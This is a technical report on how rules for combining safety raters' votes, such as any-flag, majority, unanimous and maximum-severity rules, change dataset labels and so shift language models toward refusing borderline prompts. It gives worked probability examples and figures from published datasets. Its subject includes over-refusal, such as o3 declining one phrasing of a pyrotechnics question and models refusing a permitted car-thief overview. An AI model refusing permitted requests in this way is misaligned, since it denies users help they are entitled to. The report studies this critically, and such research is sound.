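# How rules for combining safety raters' votes affect refusals in language models

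## Background: from raters' judgments to a model that refuses

In safety annotation, raters judge whether prompts to a language model and the model's responses are safe. Developers use these judgments to train and test models and to build filters. They usually have several raters judge each item, since any one rater can make a mistake or hold an unusual view. The raters often disagree, and an aggregation rule combines their judgments into one label. One rule follows the majority. A stricter rule labels the item "unsafe" if any rater objects. Others use the most severe harm grade that any rater gave, or record the share of raters who objected, such as 0.4 when two of five object.

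Some of these rules necessarily label more disputed items unsafe than others do, but researchers have so far gathered little direct evidence on whether a model trained on labels from those rules refuses more requests.

### Who the raters are and what they see

A rater may be a person or a model standing in for one. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had more than 70 crowdworkers, all with at least a college-level education, judge a language model's answers to provocative questions. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited raters in the United States and India to read conversations between people and a chatbot and judge the chatbot's last reply. The raters answered yes, no or unsure to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy on polarising topics and endorsements, typically taking about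 two minutes per conversation. A "yes" to any question made that rater's overall judgment "unsafe". In this report, a flag is a single rater's judgment that an item is unsafe.

The raters for *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, had a narrower task. They received each item with its risk category and the relevant safety rule, and decided only whether the item broke that rule.

Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues. The larger release of BeaverTails averaged 3.34 judgments per question-answer pair. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, used three raters per item for the test data of their guard model, a classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. BabelSafe used ten. Models also do some of the labeling work. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 check the labels on their synthetic training data,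 then compared 500 of its labels with human raters' votes. GPT-4 and the raters agreed on whether the prompt was harmful for 92 percent of items, and on whether the response was harmful for 82 percent.

### Labels on prompts, on responses and on pairs of responses

Raters can label a prompt alone, a response (usually read with its prompt), or a pair of responses, where the label records which one they prefer. BeaverTails counts a question and its answer as safe only if together they carry no risk in any of 14 harm categories, so a harmful question with a careful answer can count as safe. Ji and colleagues asked raters to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, because a detailed recipe for methamphetamine would score high on helpfulness and very badly on harmlessness. Safety labels can also affect preference rankings. The BeaverTails raters saw the earlier safe-or-unsafe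 labels when they ranked responses, and for harmlessness they had to rank every safe response above every unsafe one, so a single disputed label could settle several comparisons.

None of these labels records whether the model refused. Rao and colleagues give the example of "How to kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program. A correct answer is harmless, and so is a refusal based on misreading the question as a request to commit violence. Both responses would get the same harm label, so Rao and colleagues had their raters label refusal separately.

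Labeling a prompt harmful also does not make refusal the best response. Ji and colleagues argue that people who ask harmful questions are not always malicious, and that a good assistant would guide them toward something better instead of declining to answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reached a similar position from the opposite concern, that refusal training lets dangerous answers through. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, they gave two versions of one question to o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse. Both asked for the current, wiring and battery details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One version read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 refused. Both requested the same information, so the different outcomes depended on a judgment about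 the prompt's apparent intent.

Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to judge the model's output. The model may answer directly, give a high-level answer without operational detail, or refuse and suggest something else. In a controlled comparison by OpenAI's own graders, models trained this way were safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on plainly malicious ones.

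The label produced by combining raters' votes can therefore affect refusals more or less, depending on how a developer uses it. OpenAI's earlier policy called for outright refusal of prompts that sought advice on wrongdoing or too closely resembled such requests, so labeling a prompt harmful was close to an instruction to refuse it. Under the newer policy, a model may still partially answer a prompt with that label.

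### The path from votes to a refusal

Suppose a user asks for the most effective strategies that car thieves use, a model responds with a general overview, and two of five raters flag the response. The aggregation rule turns the five judgments into one label, which is "unsafe" under some rules and "safe" under others. The developer uses many such labels, or rankings that depend on them, to train a reward model, which learns to score responses roughly as the raters' combined judgments would. The developer then trains the language model to favour responses that score well. If the overview is labelled unsafe and a polite refusal is labelled safe, the safety part of the score favours the refusal. After enough similar examples, the model may learn to decline questions of this kind, including ones that no rater saw. Ji and colleagues used a version of this process in which they trained one model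 on helpfulness rankings and another on harmlessness rankings, then used both to fine-tune Alpaca-7B, a small language model. An unsafe label makes a refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the helpfulness score can favour answering. Labels can also affect users more directly, when a developer trains a guard model on them and uses it to block prompts or replies.

Over-refusal means declining a request that the developer's own policy allows. For example, the OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe lets a model answer the car-thief question with a broad overview of commonly known methods but nothing more specific, so a model that replies only that it cannot help has over-refused. The question is also plausibly a borderline prompt, meaning one on which competent raters who follow the same guidelines split. A refusal tilt occurs when a model declines more borderline prompts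 because of how the developer combined the votes, with the votes themselves unchanged. A tilt amounts to over-refusal only where the policy would have allowed an answer, since some borderline prompts deserve a refusal.

Much research on over-refusal concerns easier cases. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which also uses the Python question, describes the problem as the rejection of benign prompts that superficially resemble toxic ones. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) lists five test collections, including XSTest and OR-Bench, and concludes from them that over-refusal is common. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six models and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated. This suggests that recent models handle benign prompts with alarming words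 well, but it is weak evidence about borderline prompts. The choice of rule can change the label of a borderline prompt, but when every rater calls the Python question safe, majority voting and the strictest rule give it the same label.

### How often raters disagree

Small panels show roughly how much raters disagree. In BeaverTails, raters agreed 81.68 percent of the time on whether a response was safe, but only 60.91 percent of the time on which of two responses was less harmful. Rao and colleagues report Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their three raters reached 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful, 0.50 on whether a response was harmful, and 0.72 on whether the response was a refusal. People evidently recognise refusals more reliably than harm. In *BabelSafe*, agreement was also higher on prompts than on responses, at 88.1 percent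 for the original queries and 72.6 percent for responses, though these figures compare individual raters with labels that a model had produced.

DICES has enough ratings per item to show how a large population would divide over it, which three or five votes cannot show. Its conversations run to at most five turns and come from a corpus in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. One part holds 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India. The other holds 350 conversations, each rated by all 123 raters in a separate American pool. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving the same answer to everything. Of the 36,400 overall ratings that remained, just over 60 percent were safe, 33 percent unsafe and 6 percent unsure.

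Those totals could in principle hide unanimity on each conversation, with everyone flagging the same third. They do not. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, reanalysed the 350 conversations with a slightly more lenient filter that left 112 raters, and published examples with the share who flagged each reply:

| The chatbot's final reply | Raters who flagged it |
|---|---|
| Declines to explain a political preference | 8.0% |
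| Says many women straighten their hair to look beautiful or professional | 28.6% |
| Asks what the Holocaust is | 45.5% |
| Says it could not find a good joke about white people and asks for one | 47.3% |
| Gives a noncommittal answer on whether marriage between siblings is incest | 77.7% |

The share of all suitable raters who would flag an item is its flag rate, written *p*. A project can't observe *p* directly, so it estimates it from the vote share, the proportion of its own panel that flagged the item. How closely the vote share matches *p* depends heavily on the size of the panel. When Movva and colleagues split the 112 raters at random into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95, so a pool of that size gives consistent results. The average of three random raters correlated with the full pool at only 0.72, and the median single rater at 0.51. Part of that shortfall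 is unavoidable, because one yes-or-no vote cannot match a graded share. Still, two panels of three can easily vote differently on the same reply without anyone making a mistake.

The flag rate also depends on who counts as a suitable rater. Trust and safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34 percent of them. The experts chose unsafe and the crowd safe in 30 percent of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4 percent. The conversations are provocative, and half were chosen because they had earlier been labelled unsafe, so the two groups probably disagree less often on ordinary traffic. The labels also apply to an older chatbot's replies, so the figures do not carry over directly to prompts.

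Using models as raters does not eliminate disagreement. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five language models label responses from BeaverTails and found that any two conflicted on 10 to 20 percent of items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers text annotation more broadly, reports that models disagree with one another most on the texts that also divide people. A model's judgments can also differ systematically from people's. In tests by Movva and colleagues, GPT-4 tended to pass harmless-looking advice that most people had flagged, and to flag stereotypes that most people had let through.

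### Why they disagree

Oesterling and colleagues separated three causes. They fitted a simple, readable model to each DICES rater's labels to infer the rules the rater seemed to follow, and compared those rules with rules fitted to the expert labels.

Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe when the user had said something vile but the chatbot had replied acceptably. They were supposed to judge only the reply. Oesterling and colleagues call this an operational failure, and the remedy is better instructions and quality control. The mistake is understandable because Aroyo and colleagues themselves describe the questions as asking whether "the conversation" contains harmful content.

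Policy ambiguity is a gap in the guidelines. When a chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, the experts called the reply safe, while some raters thought it had tacitly accepted what the user said. The guidelines were unclear about whether changing the subject was good enough, so the developer has to clarify them.

The remaining cause is value pluralism, meaning that people hold different views of what is harmful. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and ringed by a wall of ice, and the chatbot answered warmly about the wonders of nature before asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, and older raters were more likely to accept it. Clearer wording would not remove such a difference, so somebody has to decide whose view the label should reflect. In *Intersectionality in Conversational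 AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) describe a starker case from the same ratings. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. It was flagged by 70 percent of Black raters and 36 percent of White raters, though these subgroups had only 23 and 25 members. Group membership also explains only part of the spread. Movva and colleagues found that raters of the same race and gender often varied as much in their agreement with GPT-4 as the whole pool did.

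The boundaries between these sources of disagreement are blurry, as Oesterling and colleagues concede, because clarifying an ambiguous policy often means choosing between values. Separating operational failures from the other two is still useful for the arithmetic of voting. The flag rate is defined for suitable raters who follow the guidelines, so it includes disagreement from ambiguity or values but excludes operational failures, while a real panel's vote share includes all three.

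### A prompt that 30 percent of raters would flag

To compare the rules on a single borderline prompt, suppose the car-thief question has a flag rate of 30 percent (*p* = 0.3), meaning that three in ten of all suitable raters would call it unsafe and the rest would call it safe. Nobody has polled raters on this question, but the rate would be ordinary in DICES, where 28.6 percent of raters flagged the reply about straightened hair. The developer's policy allows a general overview in reply, so a flat refusal would be an over-refusal. A panel of five drawn at random from these raters will most often include one or two who flag the prompt, but it may include none, or four. The raters and their views stay the same under every rule, and only the way their votes are combined changes.

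## Counting flags: any-rater, majority and unanimous rules

The any-flag, majority and unanimous rules all label an item unsafe if at least *k* of its *n* raters flag it. They differ only in the value of *k*, which is 1 for the any-flag rule and *n* for the unanimous rule, where every rater must flag the item. With five raters, *k* is 3 for the majority rule.

Since all three rules use the same count, an item that is unsafe under the unanimous rule is also unsafe under majority, and an item that is unsafe under majority is also unsafe under any-flag. This is true of any set of votes. Switching from majority to any-flag can therefore add unsafe labels to a dataset but can't remove any.

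The threshold for labeling an item unsafe also sets the threshold for labeling it safe. If one flag is enough to label an item unsafe, every rater must approve the item for it to be labeled safe. In general, with *n* raters, a rule that requires *k* votes for "unsafe" requires *n* − *k* + 1 votes for "safe".

### How often each rule labels an item unsafe

How many labels would change depends on the flag rate *p* and on the size of the panel. Suppose a project draws *n* raters at random from a large population and they vote independently. The probability that exactly *i* of them flag the item is C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick *i* raters out of *n*. The item gets the unsafe label when the count reaches *k*, so the probability of that label is the sum of these terms from *k* upwards:

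P(unsafe) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from *k* to *n*

If n raters each flag an item independently with probability p, the any-flag rule labels it unsafe with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, because the item is safe only when nobody flags it. The unanimous rule labels it unsafe with probability pⁿ, because every rater must flag it.

With five raters and a flag rate of 30 percent, the car-thief question gets no flags in 16.8 percent of panels, one in 36.0 percent, two in 30.9 percent, three in 13.2 percent, four in 2.8 percent and five in 0.2 percent. The any-flag rule therefore labels the question unsafe 83 percent of the time, and the majority rule does so 16 percent of the time. The two rules give different labels only when one or two raters flag the question, which happens in two thirds of panels.

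The same calculation for other flag rates gives these chances of an unsafe label:

| Flag rate *p* | Any-flag, 3 raters | Majority, 3 raters | Unanimous, 3 raters | Any-flag, 5 raters | Majority, 5 raters | Unanimous, 5 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 41.0% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 48.8% | 10.4% | 0.8% | 67.2% | 5.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 65.7% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 83.2% | 16.3% | 0.2% |
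| 0.4 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 6.4% | 92.2% | 31.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% | 96.9% | 50.0% | 3.1% |

Each rule has a flag rate at which an item is equally likely to be labeled safe or unsafe. With five raters, that rate is 50 percent for majority, 13 percent for any-flag and 87 percent for the unanimous rule. When an item's flag rate is close to this value, two panels from the same population will often give it opposite labels. Under majority, this happens with items that divide people, whereas under any-flag it happens with items that about seven in eight raters would pass.

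In the DICES conversations, 8 percent of raters flagged the chatbot's refusal to explain a political preference. At that rate, a panel of five raters would label the reply unsafe 34 percent of the time under the any-flag rule and 0.5 percent of the time under the majority rule. For the noncommittal answer on marriage between siblings, which 77.7 percent of raters flagged, the panel would label the reply unsafe 92 percent of the time under the majority rule but only 28 percent of the time under the unanimous rule. The unanimous rule therefore lets through replies that most people object to. A low threshold catches more of the harm that individual raters overlook, which is the main reason to use one when the consequences of missing harm are very serious.

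### Larger panels make any-flag stricter

Adding raters normally makes a measurement more reliable. This holds under the majority rule, where a label from more raters is more likely to match the view that most of the population holds. For the car-thief question, the majority rule gives an unsafe label 30 percent of the time with one rater, 22 percent with three, 16 percent with five and 8 percent with eleven.

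Under any-flag, the chance of an unsafe label instead rises with the number of raters, from 30 percent with one rater to 66 percent with three, 83 percent with five and 97 percent with ten. Each extra rater adds another chance of a flag, and no number of "safe" votes can cancel one. With enough raters, any item that even a small share of people would flag is almost certain to be labelled unsafe.

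The any-flag rule is more likely than not to label an item unsafe once *p*, the chance that a single rater flags it, exceeds 1 − 0.5^(1/n). This threshold is 0.21 with three raters, 0.13 with five and 0.07 with ten, the panel size in *BabelSafe*. With ten raters, even the reply in which the chatbot declined to discuss its political preference would have a 57 percent chance of being labeled unsafe.

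The any-flag rule is a problem for a dataset whose panels vary in size, as they did in BeaverTails. If 30 percent of raters would flag a question-answer pair, it would be labeled unsafe 66 percent of the time with three raters and 76 percent of the time with four, so its label would depend partly on how many people rated it. Sending doubtful items to additional raters would make this worse, because the extra votes could turn a safe label unsafe but never the reverse.

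Raters' mistakes accumulate in the same way. Suppose each rater wrongly flags 5 percent of plainly harmless items, perhaps by judging the user's message instead of the reply. An any-flag rule would label 23 percent of these items unsafe with five raters and 40 percent with ten. A majority rule with five raters would mislabel about one in a thousand.

One very strict rater can have a larger effect than scattered mistakes. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) built a moderation classifier for Singlish, the English creole of Singapore, and considered four language models as raters. They tested the models on 200 difficult texts they had labelled themselves, 143 as unsafe and 57 as safe. Llama 2 flagged nearly everything, including a complaint that the data science team used the charting software Tableau and earned one and a half times the writer's salary. It caught all 143 unsafe texts, but only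 73 percent of its flags were correct, so it wrongly flagged about 53 of the 57 safe texts.

Foo and Khoo dropped Llama 2, whose vote alone would have decided almost every label under the any-flag rule. A majority rule reduces the effect of a rater that flags nearly everything but doesn't eliminate it. If one of three raters flags everything, a majority needs only one more flag, so the result is the same as applying the any-flag rule to the other two. The car-thief question would then be labeled unsafe 51 percent of the time instead of 22 percent. Under the unanimous rule, a rater that flags everything has no effect on the label.

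### Ties in even panels

The any-rater and unanimous rules always produce a label, but under the majority rule an even number of raters can tie. Four raters would tie on the car-thief question 26 percent of the time. The question would be labeled unsafe 35 percent of the time if the developer counts ties as unsafe, and 8 percent if the developer counts them as safe. Breaking ties with a coin toss gives 22 percent, exactly the rate for three raters, so a developer who does this gains nothing by paying for a fourth. Ties matter less in larger panels. Ten raters would tie on this question 10 percent of the time, and the chance of an unsafe label would be 15 percent if ties count as unsafe and 5 percent if they count as safe.

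A panel with an odd number of raters can also tie. DICES raters could answer "unsure", and the crowdworkers who checked the LionGuard labels could answer "I Don't Know". If one rater does this, the number of definite votes is even, so they can split equally.

Some projects break ties by ranking the raters. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) used three language models to judge whether other models had refused or complied with requests. When valid votes tied, the largest judge that had voted decided the label. When only one judge gave a usable answer, that answer became the label. Fewer than 0.01 percent of items were left without a label. The procedure doesn't favour "unsafe" by design, but the label for each tied item depends on how strict or lenient the largest voting judge is.

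### When raters make the same mistakes

The formula assumes the raters vote independently on a given item. This assumption fails when something other than the item shifts all their votes in the same direction, such as a training session that taught everyone the same misreading of the guidelines. Raters who all flag a bomb recipe do not violate the assumption, because the recipe's high flag rate already accounts for their agreement.

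If five raters always copied one another, every rule would label the car-thief question unsafe 30 percent of the time. Real panels fall between this extreme and full independence. In a simple model where the whole panel copies one rater half the time and votes independently otherwise, the chance of an unsafe label drops from 83 to 57 percent under the any-flag rule, but rises from 16 to 23 percent under the majority rule and from 0.2 to 15 percent under the unanimous rule. This correlation narrows the gap between the rules, so the table above probably overstates their differences on real panels. Correlation also removes much of the benefit of having several raters, because a majority cannot correct a mistake that most of the panel shares.

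Recruitment can have a similar effect even if no one makes a mistake. Black raters flagged the "lynching tree" reply about twice as often as White raters did. If the two groups' flag rates are accurate, a majority of five Black raters would label it unsafe 84 percent of the time, and a majority of five White raters would do so 25 percent of the time. These figures are rough, but if a project fills each panel from one group, the choice of group can matter as much as the choice of rule.

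Language models may also share blind spots. Han and Takahashi had an outside model recheck a sample of their three judges' majority labels. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, it agreed with 90.5 percent of the unanimous labels and 71.1 percent of the split ones, so unanimity marked the easier cases. On CySecBench, a collection of prompts about cyberattacks, it agreed with only 39.3 percent of the unanimous labels. That figure comes from 28 responses, and the outside model may have been wrong. It is still a reason for caution about treating three agreeing models as three independent confirmations.

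### The rules that published projects report

Projects that state their rule usually use majority voting. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety dataset of 34,248 samples that Nvidia built to train guard models. Twelve annotators supplied at least three judgments per item, and the majority decided whether the whole conversation was safe. When the annotators had voted a conversation unsafe, three language models judged the response separately, also by majority. Ghosh and colleagues trained their guard model on the resulting labels.

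Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, used the same rule for DiaSafety, a collection of about 11,000 exchanges in which a reply is unsafe only because of what came before it. Three crowdworkers judged each exchange, and the label was whichever answer at least two of them chose. The rule covered only three of the dataset's five kinds of harm, which were insulting the user, ignoring a risk to the user's health, and expressing biased opinions. For the other two, unqualified medical advice and agreement with toxic statements, Sun and colleagues used classifiers. Crowdworkers checked 200 samples and found the classifiers right more than 92 percent of the time.

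None of these projects used an any-rater rule for its final safe-or-unsafe labels. Some, such as DICES and BeaverTails, applied an "any" rule earlier, counting a rater's judgment as unsafe if the rater found even one kind of harm. This makes individual raters' judgments stricter and raises the flag rate before the votes are combined. A majority vote over these judgments can therefore produce more unsafe labels than a majority vote on a single question about safety.

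The any-flag rule therefore appears to be rare in published safety datasets, although this is a small set of projects, and private practice may differ. Ghosh and colleagues note that Meta has not released the internal data it used to train its Llama Guard models, and that Google's ShieldGemma also relies on a closed dataset. Without the individual votes, outsiders can't recompute the labels under another rule or tell how many items had close votes.

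### LionGuard's choice of unanimity

Foo and Khoo chose a unanimous rule, the opposite of any-flag. After dropping Llama 2, they had GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 label 138,000 comments from Singaporean forums. They considered calling a text unsafe when two of the three models flagged it, or only when all three did. Against their 200 expert labels, the unanimous rule scored higher on F1, a measure that combines how many flags are correct with how many unsafe texts are caught. The models reached unanimity on fewer texts, but Foo and Khoo accepted this because they were building a dataset from scratch and put accurate labels first.

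The prompt probably made a high threshold more attractive, because it asked each model to be a "more liberal labeller" and to flag anything with a 50 percent chance of being toxic. Requiring several flags partly offsets raters' readiness to flag. On the expert set, 83.0 percent of GPT-3.5-turbo's flags were correct, compared with 96.7 percent of Claude 2's and 82.6 percent of PaLM 2's.

The unanimous rule in the table counts a text with two flags out of three as safe. For LionGuard, Foo and Khoo instead left texts with split votes out of the training data for their safe-or-unsafe classifier, which reduced the data to 99,597 texts, 72 percent of the original. They also calculated their F1 scores only on texts where the models agreed. Some of unanimity's advantage may therefore come from leaving out the hardest texts.

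Foo and Khoo also compared the models with people. Ninety-five crowdworkers labelled 11,997 of the texts, three workers to each, and all three agreed on whether a text was safe only 52.9 percent of the time. When the workers split, the any-flag rule labels the text unsafe and the unanimous rule labels it safe, so switching between the two rules would change the label on nearly half of these texts, setting aside any "I Don't Know" answers. Agreement was higher on single categories, from 67.3 percent for toxic language to 95.5 percent for self-harm. Foo and Khoo attribute the lower overall figure to the workers' tendency to call more texts unsafe, which reduced agreement on texts that were generally safe.

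When the three workers all agreed and the three models all agreed, the two groups gave the same label 94.1 percent of the time. Filtering for unanimity thus seems to leave texts that people also find clear. But the classifier is then trained without any texts that split its raters, so its behaviour on them depends on how it generalises from the easy ones.

LionGuard flagged text readily despite the strict requirements for labelling its training texts unsafe. At its default cut-off, it caught 81 percent of unsafe texts, compared with 56 percent for OpenAI's moderation service, but only 63 percent of its flags were correct, compared with 74 percent for OpenAI's. The two systems differ in much more than a voting rule, including LionGuard's training on Singlish, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of unanimity. It does show why the share of unsafe labels in training data is, by itself,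 a poor guide to how often a model will flag text.

### An any-vote rule that favours "safe"

In the rules described so far, a single flag can decide the outcome. A developer can also let a single "safe" vote decide, as in one of the rules that Han and Takahashi tested. They studied open models whose safety training had eroded when other developers adapted them. They made a small patch to restore it and scored the models' responses before and after applying it, to see whether the patched models refused more harmful requests and whether they also refused more harmless ones.

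They compared five rules for combining their three judges' votes before choosing one. Three relied wholly or partly on searching for phrases such as "I cannot". The other two, majority and what they call "optimistic any-vote", used only the judges' votes. Optimistic any-vote gives a response the desirable label if any judge chooses that label. The desirable label is "refusal" for a harmful request and "accept" for a harmless one.

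On harmful requests, a judge who says that the model complied is in effect flagging the response as unsafe. One vote for "refusal" overrides two such flags, so the response counts as unsafe only if all three judges flag it. An any-rater rule for "refusal" is therefore the same as a unanimous rule for "unsafe". Whether an "any" rule favors "safe" or "unsafe" depends on which label a single vote can assign.

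The two rules gave quite different results for the same patch. The figures below are changes in score, in percentage points, after Han and Takahashi applied it. A positive change in the last two columns means fewer refusals of harmless requests.

| Models tested | Safety, majority | Safety, any-vote | Harmless requests, majority | Harmless requests, any-vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | +8.5 | +26.6 | −2.1 | +4.7 |
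| Qwen, 1.7 billion | +3.5 | +23.4 | −1.9 | −3.3 |
| Llama, 8 billion | +1.3 | +0.8 | −4.4 | −4.9 |
| Qwen, 27 billion | +5.6 | +2.1 | −7.6 | −5.3 |

For the smallest models, the patch's apparent safety gain was three times as large under any-vote as under majority. The patch also reduced over-refusal under any-vote but slightly increased it under majority. For the larger models, safety gains were smaller under any-vote than under majority, probably because of a ceiling effect. A lenient rule may already give most unpatched responses the desirable label, leaving little room for improvement. The table lists only changes, not levels, so it is unclear how many more responses any-vote labelled as desirable than majority did.

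The choice of voting rule could make a large difference because the judges often disagreed. They were unanimous on only 22.4 percent of 275,966 responses, and the judges from the Qwen and Gemma families gave the same label to just 36.2 percent. Two judges picking at random between two labels would agree about half the time, so these two were probably applying different standards, not just making random errors. Han and Takahashi chose the majority rule, even though any-vote would have made their patch look far better on the small models. They used the combined labels to score models, not to train them, so the experiment shows that a voting rule can change the measured refusal rate without any change in the responses.

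## Taking the maximum over severity grades and harm categories

Some projects ask raters to grade how harmful an item is, for example from 0 (harmless) to 3 (extremely dangerous). Under the maximum-severity rule, the item's label is the highest grade any rater gave it. If five raters grade a prompt 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3, its label is 3.

Taking the highest severity grade that any rater gives is the same as the any-flag rule when the scale has only two grades, safe and unsafe. On a longer scale, it applies the any-flag rule at every grade. For example, the label is at least 2 if any rater gives a 2 or a 3, whatever grades the others give.

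### A worked example with four grades

Suppose 60 percent of all suitable raters would grade a borderline prompt 0, 25 percent would grade it 1, 10 percent 2 and 5 percent 3. Their mean grade is 0.25 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.6.

In a panel of *n* independent raters, the maximum is at least 1 unless all of them give a 0, which has probability 0.60ⁿ. It is at least 2 unless everyone gives a 0 or a 1 (probability 0.85ⁿ), and it is 3 unless everyone gives less than that (0.95ⁿ). Adding up the chances of reaching each grade gives the average label that such panels would produce:

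Expected maximum = (1 − 0.60ⁿ) + (1 − 0.85ⁿ) + (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

The expected maximum severity grade is 0.6 with one rater, 1.3 with three, 1.7 with five and 2.2 with ten. Adding raters is enough to move the same prompt's rating from nearly harmless to moderately dangerous.

The mean of a panel's grades has an expected value of 0.6 at any panel size. The median, or middle grade, works like a majority rule at every grade when the panel is odd. Its expected value is 0.42 with three raters and 0.35 with five, falling towards the 0 that most of the population would give. The chances of each label are:

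| Label | Maximum, 3 raters | Maximum, 5 raters | Median, 3 raters | Median, 5 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 7.8% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 36.6% | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| 2 | 24.3% | 33.0% | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 22.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

For the panel that gave 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3, the maximum is 3, the mean 0.8 and the median 0. If the last rater had given a 1 instead, the maximum would drop to 1 and the mean to 0.4, while the median would stay at 0. A single severe grade therefore raises the mean without determining it. Whether 0.8 counts as unsafe depends on the developer's cut-off.

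Several projects with graded labels used a rule other than the maximum. *MOMENTA* (2021), a system for detecting harmful memes, had three annotators grade each meme as harmless, partially harmful or very harmful. The annotators often split two to one, for example between partially harmful and very harmful, and the researchers used the majority grade. When all three differed, the researchers brought in another person. *AcuityBench* (2026), a benchmark on how urgently patients need care, had five emergency physicians rate each case and used the median rating as the label. When only four ratings were usable and the middle two differed, the label was sometimes the higher of those two, but a single extreme rating could not set it.

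*CAPSafe* (2026), which covers hazards for AI agents that act in the physical world, averages two language models' severity ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. Ratings of 7 and 9 make a hazard "high", but taking the maximum would make it "severe". The two models ranked the hazards in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94. Two models can agree on the order even if one grades every hazard a point higher, and the maximum would then always be the harsher model's grade.

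The more widely raters disagree, the further the maximum can be from the other grades. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), several annotators graded 225 prompts from a dataset that deliberately targets borderline cases, using a four-point harm scale. When two annotators disagreed, they were usually one grade apart. On such data, taking the maximum would often raise a label by one grade, and a jump from 0 to 3 would be less common.

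### One vote for "needs intervention"

Published safety datasets rarely seem to use a maximum-severity rule across raters. The clearest case is *ProsocialDialog* (2022), which contains 58,137 conversations where GPT-3 expresses bad ideas and crowdworkers steer it towards better behaviour. Three workers judged whether GPT-3's side of each conversation was casual, needed caution or needed intervention. Intervention, the top grade, was for situations where someone should contact another human instead of relying on a chatbot, including threats of violence, health problems and illegal activities.

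A single vote for intervention sets the label, because the researchers held that such situations "cannot be missed". A conversation is labeled casual only if all three workers vote that way. The remaining conversations, with one, two or three votes for caution, are labeled "possibly needs caution", "probably needs caution" and "needs caution" respectively. Merging those three labels would give exactly the maximum-severity rule.

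The five labels show disagreement about caution but not about intervention. Two votes for "casual" and one for "needs intervention" produce the same label as three votes for "needs intervention", so the label hides even the widest disagreements. If 5 percent of workers would give the car-thief question the top grade because it concerns an illegal activity, 14 percent of three-worker panels would label it "needs intervention". The workers also wrote a one-sentence reason for each judgment, so a developer could check whether a lone vote came from a misreading.

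The label was meant to bring in a person, not to tell the chatbot to refuse. But for someone who only wanted to know how thieves work, a chatbot that suggested contacting a human instead of answering would be about as unhelpful as one that refused.

### Unsafe if any harm category applies

A rule also takes a maximum, though less visibly, when raters check a list of possible harms and an item counts as unsafe if any one applies. Suppose there are five categories, and a rater flags each of them independently 5 percent of the time. The rater would then flag 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent, of items. With three such raters working independently, each item faces fifteen judgments, and a rule that counts any flag would label 54 percent of items unsafe.

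In practice, the categories overlap. A threat against an ethnic group is both violent and hateful, so a rater who flags it for one reason will probably flag it for the other. This correlation concentrates the flags on fewer items. If a rater who flags one category always flags all five, a single rater flags 5 percent of items and at least one of three raters flags 14 percent. If raters do this half the time and otherwise judge the categories independently, the figures are 14 and 36 percent. Categories that never occur together would give slightly higher figures than independent ones, 25 and 58 percent.

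DICES applies a maximum-severity rule to each rater's answers, with the grades no, unsure and yes. A single "yes" makes the rater's overall judgment unsafe, and if there is no "yes", a single "unsure" makes it unsure. Aroyo and colleagues asked 16 detailed safety questions about each of the 350 conversations. If the answers had been independent, a "yes" rate of 2.5 percent per question would have produced the overall unsafe rate of 33 percent. The real "yes" answers surely overlapped, so the rate per question was probably higher.

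A single overall judgment avoids this accumulation. Movva and colleagues asked language models to judge the same conversations with one score from 1 to 5 that took all the criteria into account.

Whether a reply is labelled unsafe also depends on whether a project combines categories or raters first. Three raters might object to the same reply, one because it is biased, one because it is false and one because it gives dangerous advice. If each rater's objections are combined first, as in DICES, all three call the reply unsafe. Sun and colleagues instead took a majority vote on each category that their crowdworkers judged, and none of the three objections would win such a vote. In the example with five independent categories, a majority vote of three raters would label 13 percent of items unsafe if it were taken on their overall judgments, but under 4 percent if a majority had to agree on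 the same category.

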